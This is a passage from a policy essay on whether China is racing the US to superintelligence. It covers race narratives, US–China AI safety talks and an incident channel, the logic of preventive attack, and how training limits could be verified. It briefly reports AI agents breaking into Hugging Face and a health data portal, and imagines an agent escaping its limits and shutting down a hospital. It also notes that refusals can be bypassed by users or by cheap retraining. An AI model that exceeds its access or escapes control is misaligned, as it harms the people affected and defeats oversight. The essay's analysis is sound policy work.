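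A government can miss an AI adoption target by a year without losing much. A plan to reach superintelligence first would presumably have other targets, such as for the size of training runs, although a government might keep those secret.

Public funding is also modest. In early 2025, China set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The same year, Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years. Alibaba's planned investment is less than a tenth of the $600 billion that Meta has committed to infrastructure in the United States.

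The Cipher Brief piece argues from the companies' behaviour that China is competing to spread AI rather than to reach a threshold first. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has more than 100 million daily users. Zhipu gets over 60% of its revenue from helping businesses use AI, and another developer, MiniMax, gets about 70% from selling access to its models abroad. People have downloaded Alibaba's free Qwen models more than 700 million times, and Alibaba earns money when they rent its cloud computers. The author thinks China usually aims for "good enough" models and competes on price and speed.

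The piece argues against American policy, and some of its figures favour its case. For example, it puts the American lead at only two or three months, well below most estimates. But the companies' habit of publishing their models does suggest that they don't believe in a decisive lead, because a company that expected a six-month lead to grow into permanent dominance would be foolish to give away its best work.

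### Racing with fewer chips

The same facts could mean that China is racing as fast as it can with too few chips. A company that doesn't have enough chips for the largest training runs has good reasons to work on cheap models, sell them to businesses and release them to attract outside developers. If it had the chips, it might do what OpenAI does, so its choices alone don't show what its aims are.

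Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that the company's main aim was AGI, and later that year he described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. DeepSeek's chief executive has complained publicly that "money has never been the problem for us" but that the ban on advanced chips is. At a debate covered by IT Brief UK, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, quoted him as evidence that export controls work.

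China is also trying to make up for the missing chips. According to the Australian university UTS (2025), Huawei's Ascend 910C is comparable to leading American chips. Huawei connects 384 of them in a system called CloudMatrix, which needs far more chips and electricity than Nvidia's equivalent. China can more easily spare the electricity because, according to the Cipher Brief article, it adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined.

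Beijing's response to Nvidia's H20 chip helps distinguish its aims from those of companies. When Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. A government that thought AGI was close and that the winner would take everything would want every chip it could get. Beijing gave up some computing power to protect its own chipmakers, and perhaps to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. It may also have had real security concerns or been bargaining for better chips. Either way, its behaviour is easier to explain if it expects a long contest.

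So China's leaders seem to want wide adoption and independence from American technology more than they want to reach superintelligence first. Some of the companies may want all three.

Xi's own speeches stress cooperation. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI development shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country", and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". These remarks deserve the same caution as Trump's slogans, because the country that is behind has more to gain from sharing, and developing countries are potential customers for Chinese AI.

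### How the story of a race spreads

It isn't clear that China is racing to superintelligence, yet many Americans think it is. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) may help explain why. It traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to win policies they wanted. The Transformer article, written by one of the four, summarises much of the paper's evidence.

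The alarm about Chinese AI began with the Chinese State Council's 2017 plan. The defence consultancy Booz Allen and a Washington think tank responded with a sponsored magazine article that described a contest at least as important as the space race. Companies soon found the idea useful. In 2018, when senators questioned Zuckerberg about a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned them that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors.

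Defence contractors used the argument to ask for more spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That may have been true of some government spending, but American private investment was several times China's. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

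"Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that arms-race language brings American AI firms support from their own government and possibly from others.

Companies have used the idea of an AI race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China can't catch up, while Nvidia wants looser ones so that China keeps using American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win the race. Biden's officials cited the race when they restricted chip exports, and Trump's have cited it when they cut regulation. The idea of a race makes a policy seem urgent, but commercial interests and the president's preferences probably matter a great deal in determining which policy is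 chosen.

Company lobbying explains the 2022 chip controls less well, because the controls cost chipmakers sales. Transformer traces them instead to a small group of researchers and officials. A national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. The people involved in the 2022 controls included Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission and had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra, who later testified for Anthropic.

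According to Transformer, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the idea spread among policymakers that AGI would come soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. This is the best American evidence that a belief in a decisive lead affected policy. But the first big round of export controls came a month before ChatGPT, when the military uses of advanced computing were already reason enough for them, so the belief may have done more to expand the controls than to start them. Transformer also says that two institutions that promoted these ideas, RAND and a Georgetown University research centre, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. That foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder.

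### Sincere believers and sound fears

The Transformer article accepts that some advocates of the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Making money from a belief doesn't show that it is insincere. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Someone who believed his essay would make those investments, but he now also profits when other people believe it.

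Some of the fears also have a sound basis. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations. The attacks are a reason to worry about Chinese hacking with AI, whether or not anyone can gain a decisive lead. They are weaker evidence that China must be stopped from building frontier models, because the attackers used an American one.

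Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He could be right about where the story came from even if some Chinese leaders privately think about superintelligence that way. Beijing publishes much less of its internal debate than Washington does, so a lack of public statements from Chinese leaders is hard to interpret.

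### What Beijing hears

Some evidence suggests that American talk of a race, backed by export controls, makes Beijing more suspicious. In 2024 American officials met a Chinese delegation in Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI. The Chinese treated runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Sullivan told the newspaper that the Chinese see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". That suspicion is reasonable from Beijing's side, because a limit agreed while the United States is ahead could keep it ahead.

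Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which the United States takes harsher measures to hold back Chinese AI and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Something like this happened with trade in the autumn of 2025. The United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and within two weeks China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both governments suspended the new measures after Trump and Xi met at the end of October. The sequence looks like a security dilemma, although the two countries were already in a wider fight over tariffs.

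It is less clear that American pressure has made China want superintelligence. China was trying to make its own advanced chips long before the US export controls of 2022, which mainly gave it another reason to do so. If American fears eventually turn China into the rival Washington describes, the early signs would be greater secrecy about Chinese models and a large state programme to train them, neither of which was obvious by late 2026.

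### Whether rivals can still talk

The failed talks of 2024 suggest that belief in a race can prevent cooperation, but that November the US and Chinese governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan said the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm in both capitals about the model's hacking abilities led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. In this case, fear that AI helps attackers seems to have made the governments more willing to talk. That makes sense if both thought criminals or the AI itself might attack them, since neither could remove those dangers by winning the race. But both leaders also wanted a successful summit, and talks about AI were easy to announce.

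The US and Chinese governments reached an agreement when Xi visited Washington in late September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due "by November", and a channel for reporting incidents. The State Council's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but refers to AI throughout and puts the next exchange in November. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On the last day of the visit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

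The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent escaped its limits and shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of Brookings gives this kind of accident as an example of what the channel should cover. Such an accident is plausible, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said one had got into a government health data portal.

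Setting up the channel is harder than announcing it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which incidents to share. Each would also have to trust the other with sensitive information, since a description of how an AI escaped could show a rival how capable the AI was. A government that had attacked deliberately could also use the channel to claim that the attack was an accident, so the other government would want a way to check.

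Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American security official, thinks the September result may be close to the most the two countries can achieve, given their relationship. He believes deeper cooperation is difficult because the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. This is roughly what the models of a close race would predict.

In November the governments were still working out the details. Bessent said the dialogue had begun and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development on 12 November. Four days later Washington announced its new restrictions on overseas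 data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, and left out the chip dispute. But Trump rejected international regulation of AI in his speech there.

Belief in a race hasn't stopped the two governments from talking. In June Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk on AI, but by November he was promoting the dialogue. In the talks so far, though, neither country has been asked to slow down, accept inspectors or give up computing power. A government could believe that the winner will take everything and still want a warning when the other side loses control of an AI agent. Sharing testing methods would be a slightly harder test of whether governments that believe this will cooperate, because safer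 models might help the rival compete, and a limit on training would be a much harder test.

The arrangement also depends heavily on two people. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A promise between leaders may not outlast them, so it does little to solve the commitment problem. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. In late November, the newspaper still described the incident channel's scope and operation as unclear.

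## What evidence could change these beliefs

A government that believes the winner of the AI race will dominate would probably refuse a limit on training, so it matters whether any evidence could change that belief.

### Five claims in one belief

The belief that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else combines five claims:

- AI speeds up its own development enough to open a large gap.
- The gap survives copying and theft.
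- The leader turns the gap into military power.
- That power defeats its rivals' defences and nuclear deterrents.
- The leader chooses to use it against them.

If someone gives each of the five claims a 90% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, they should give the whole belief a chance of about 59% (0.9⁵). Lowering any one of the five to 30% reduces the total to about 20%. Someone who is confident that submarines will stay hidden can therefore doubt the whole belief without a view on how fast AI research will go.

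Multiplying the probabilities of these claims can easily give too low a total, because the claims aren't independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research runs away. If it does, AI has a 60% chance of defeating nuclear deterrents, and otherwise it has none. The chance that both happen is 30%, which is also the overall chance that AI defeats deterrents. Multiplying that 30% by 50% again would count the same doubt twice and give 15%.

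Even a low total may not stop a government from racing if it fears a large enough loss. Say that being dominated would cost it 1,000, and that racing costs 5 and lowers the chance of the rival getting there first by 20 percentage points. Racing is then worthwhile if the government gives the belief more than a 2.5% chance. Evidence that lowered its estimate from 59% to 20% would be a large change of mind, but the government would still race. If racing also added five percentage points to the risk of an equally costly AI disaster, the threshold would rise to 27.5%, and the same evidence would stop it. Learning more about the dangers of hurrying can therefore matter as much as learning more about the lead. (All these figures are invented.)

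### What would count for and against each claim

| Claim | Should raise belief in it | Should lower belief in it |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development | Research teams with the newest AI progress several times faster than similar teams with older AI and the same chips | AI does most of the research at several companies, but progress stays steady |
| The gap survives copying and theft | Followers fall further behind for several years running | Followers match a surprise advance within months |
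| The gap becomes military power | An AI-designed weapon goes from idea to working units in months | Better AI makes little difference in exercises once the other side adapts |
| That power defeats deterrents | A navy's AI can track the navy's own submarines for months | The submarines stay hidden from the navy's best sensors |
| The leader would use it | The leader uses smaller advantages to extort concessions | The leader accepts a heavy penalty for misusing its power |

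Only a leading AI company could run the experiment with research teams, because nobody else has the newest models and enough chips. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and those evaluators could check that the teams were alike. Beijing might still distrust evaluators chosen by American companies and suspect that a report of slow progress was a trick. Results from one kind of research may also be weak evidence about others. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields.

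Rivals can check more of the evidence on copying, since anyone can download an open model and compare it with a released closed one. They can't test models that companies haven't released. A spy agency that has stolen one has strong evidence that the lead won't last, but if it reveals the theft, the victim will improve its security. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time. They also expect breakthroughs to become public, because private companies lead the field and have commercial reasons to publicise them. But Anthropic held back Mythos for months, which suggests that publicity is less certain than they assumed.

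Armed forces can test in exercises whether better AI wins battles, but they keep many of the results secret and have reason to publicise the flattering ones. A real war would be more convincing because both sides could see the result, though the winner might have won because it had more ammunition. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares the competition to a sport with several events. The comparison fits here because a country could build the best model and still be slow to equip its army with it.

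A government can learn about its own nuclear deterrent by hunting its own submarines, but the result is unlikely to convince a rival. The government probably wouldn't admit finding them, and the rival would expect it to announce that they stayed hidden whether or not that was true. The Washington Times (2025) quotes testimony by Jim Mitre of RAND about a possible "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyberattack, though it would still have its missiles. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI-assisted research could make it practical to destroy those too. This prediction concerns future inventions, so a failed submarine hunt today is only weak evidence against it.

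### Why good evidence may not persuade

A report is informative only if its author would have said something different had the facts been different. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance of a runaway speed-up in AI research. An independent evaluator would report a speed-up 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, so the official should raise the estimate to 69% after such a report. A company looking for investors might report a speed-up 90% of the time if it were real and 70% of the time if it weren't. The official should then raise the estimate only to 24%, even if everything in the company's report is true.

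Many of the people who know most about AI also have a financial stake in it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that a country leading the race should not oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. But he notes that the American government has little influence over beliefs about AGI compared with companies that want to encourage investment.

Independent replication is the usual way to check results from a biased source, but it is hard here because an outsider would need the company's model, its software and a great many chips. A rival could run the experiment once it had an equally good model, but by then the gap it was worried about would have closed.

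Some people hold the belief in a form that no evidence could refute, because they can answer any objection by granting AGI another power. In Fearon's example, the objection is that a country facing perfect missile defences could still smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities, and the reply is that perhaps AGI would detect every smuggler. Fearon points out that anyone who grants AGI unlimited powers has no good reason to race for it, because they couldn't trust even their own government with such powers, and that they should want to destroy the research everywhere.

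Governments also respond slowly to reassuring evidence because, as Van Evera said of military spending, overlooking a threat looks much worse than wasting money on one. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, accept that nobody can know how AI will develop, but want Washington to prepare for hard choices anyway. Writing plans for a crisis can be cheap and harmless, but they also want steps that would "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness", which Beijing might see as racing.

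### When better evidence makes an attack more likely

Sometimes evidence does change beliefs but makes the situation worse. Clark worried that leaders who understand how powerful AI may become are more likely to consider a preventive attack.

In the earlier example based on Powell's condition, the laggard attacks if it sees more than about a 45% chance of being dominated. Suppose it gives each of the five claims an 80% chance. Its estimated chance of being dominated is then 33%, so it doesn't attack. If a trustworthy experiment then proves that AI is speeding up its own development, the estimate rises to 41%. If it later becomes clear that copying and theft won't close the gap, the estimate reaches 51% and the laggard attacks, although nobody has deceived it and it has drawn the right conclusion each time.

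The leader could have prevented this by lowering the laggard's estimate of how likely the leader was to use its power from 80% to 60%. The total would then have been 38%. So a leader that proves how powerful its AI is should offer some evidence about its intentions at the same time.

Evidence of a shared danger seems to have a different effect. When Mythos alarmed Washington and Beijing in the spring of 2026, the Los Angeles Times quoted Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, as saying there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face, and by November, according to Sputnik, Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". An accident like that shows that AI is powerful but not that any government controls that power, so it gives each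 side less reason to fear the other's ambitions. It could still make a government want to sabotage a rival's careless project.

### Showing that a leader would hold back

Patell and Guest argue that restraint towards rivals is in America's own interest, because a war with a near-equal would do the country great harm even if it won. The United States sometimes showed such restraint during the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces for stability even when that made it less able to win a nuclear war.

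A government's intentions are hard to prove. It can try to show them by making a sacrifice, but only some sacrifices are informative. In an invented example that fits the model, avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to any American government. Dominating the rival later would be worth another 60 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one.

Paying a cost up front, whatever happens later, can't show a rival that a government is restrained, however large the payment. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the attack, but an aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would also gain the chance to dominate. The same problem applies to a cost that America must keep paying whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base.

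A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful. If it is above 60, even an aggressive government will keep its word, so the rival can rely on the promise without knowing which kind of government it faces. But a penalty that large is hard to find. Damage to America's reputation would be some deterrent, since its leaders might rather be admired than rule as tyrants, but Patell and Guest doubt that it would be enough.

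They therefore consider having the United States deposit something valuable with a third party, which would keep it if America broke the promise. If the deposit were money, America could wait until it got it back and then attack. Computer chips might work better, because America could keep them in a country it didn't control and use them remotely for as long as it liked, while the host could seize or destroy them if America attacked anyone.

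Choosing the size of the deposit is also hard. If AI made the economy ten times larger, domination might be worth 600, and a deposit of 60 would no longer deter anyone. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A dominant America might also take its deposit back by force, though it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

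Developers could also try to make domination impossible, instead of difficult, by building AI that refuses to help with it. But users often find ways around such refusals, and ordinary scientific research by AI could lead to dangerous weapons anyway. Each AI would also have to pass the same limits on to the systems it helped to build, and people might then be unable to correct a mistake in those limits.

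Weapons could also have limits. For example, a missile might disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. This would only require tracking the missile's location, which is much easier than determining whether its owner had been attacked first. The rival would still need confidence that America had no unrestricted missiles elsewhere.

The measures America could take soon are weaker. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, or require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Congress could also remove the exceptions that let presidents delay telling it about covert operations. Rules aimed specifically at AI weapons might backfire, because a rival could take them as a sign that such weapons were coming.

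Patell and Guest don't claim that any of these near-term measures would be enough alone. But in the example above, the leader only had to lower the rival's estimate from 80% to 60%, and several weak signals together might do that. None of these measures would reassure a rival whose main fear was that America would lose control of its AI.

### Preparing without settling the question

A government that can't prove its intentions can still try to make AI attacks less damaging. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence on AI, and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, they would make their societies harder to damage by protecting power grids and networks, dispersing data centres and practising recovery from disasters.

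He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. In his view, nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM each side constantly threatens to attack first. In early 2026, he also predicted that the first serious AI incidents might come within months, and that few deliberate attacks using AI would come from great powers. Resilience would help against criminals and runaway AI as well as China.

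Mazarr's plan depends on his view that AI will advance gradually and unevenly. He accepts that a single dramatic threshold could make governments fear strategic defeat and change their behaviour. If a government followed his advice to keep investing, a rival could also see that as racing.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make the AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI weapons as they appear. They consider an all-out race, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage, a serious danger in itself, and they want to leave later leaders as many options as possible.

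Neither strategy requires anyone to decide whether a decisive lead is possible. In the earlier example, if resilience reduced the loss from a rival's victory from 1,000 to 200, the threshold for racing would rise from 2.5% to 12.5%. A government could then slow down without being as sure that the danger was unreal.

Resilience alone may not deter cheap attacks. Mueller notes that a government may try an attack that will probably fail if it costs almost nothing, which is true of many cyberattacks more than of missile strikes. He therefore recommends getting better at identifying attackers, which makes retaliation more credible without threatening anyone who hasn't attacked.

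### Why arms control fits AI badly

Governments could also try to remove the fear by agreeing on limits and inspecting each other. Vaynman and Volpe think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so intertwined that inspections would expose secrets. Nuclear technology, by contrast, is confined to fairly few places, so an inspector at a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

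Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example with separate hardware or a digital mark that inspectors can check. Governments have separated similar technologies before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but by the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos while the space rockets stayed above ground. Vaynman and Volpe want a "cartel" of leading countries and companies to set the standards and make others follow them in return for access to military AI. Companies might join for fear of losing customers. American chemical firms accepted the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

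A mark can identify a system as military, but unmarked systems may still be military. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that cartel members will cheat if they can keep an advantage secret for long, or if the advantage is large. They assume that being first to AGI would not let a country eliminate its adversaries. Governments that believe a lead would be decisive would therefore have little reason to join, so the cartel could form only after that belief had weakened.

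### What inspectors could establish about training

Limits on large training runs look easier to check than limits on what AI can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that nobody can yet verify directly that a project isn't dangerous, because people understand the dangers too poorly. It proposes verifying instead that AI chips aren't being used for large training runs. Inspectors would first exclude hardware that couldn't support such a run, like a home computer, and then monitor the rest.

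Inspectors would also have to find the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using infrared satellite images, suppliers' records and visits to suspicious sites to find hidden data centres. At declared sites, inspectors could check building designs for hidden rooms and use cameras to make sure nobody tampers with or diverts the chips. These methods work less well if developers learn to spread training over many small sites.

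Special security hardware could provide more detail. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how it could help verify compliance with a limit on model size or a rule that models must pass certain safety tests. Proving that a data centre had not done something forbidden would require verifiable records of nearly all its significant work. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that this hardware may still take several years to develop.

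Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for 95% of their work, leaving the equivalent of 5,000 chips unexplained. If a forbidden training run needs 50,000 chips for 100 days, the owner would need 1,000 days to do it there in secret. Inspectors could therefore rule out a quick, large run at that site, but not a small run there or a large run at a site they hadn't found.

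Their assurance would also weaken as training became more efficient. If the same run needed only a tenth of the computing power, the owner could finish it in 100 days with the unexplained chips. Anyone with a model's files can also cheaply retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so inspectors would have to keep checking that nobody had changed a model they had approved.
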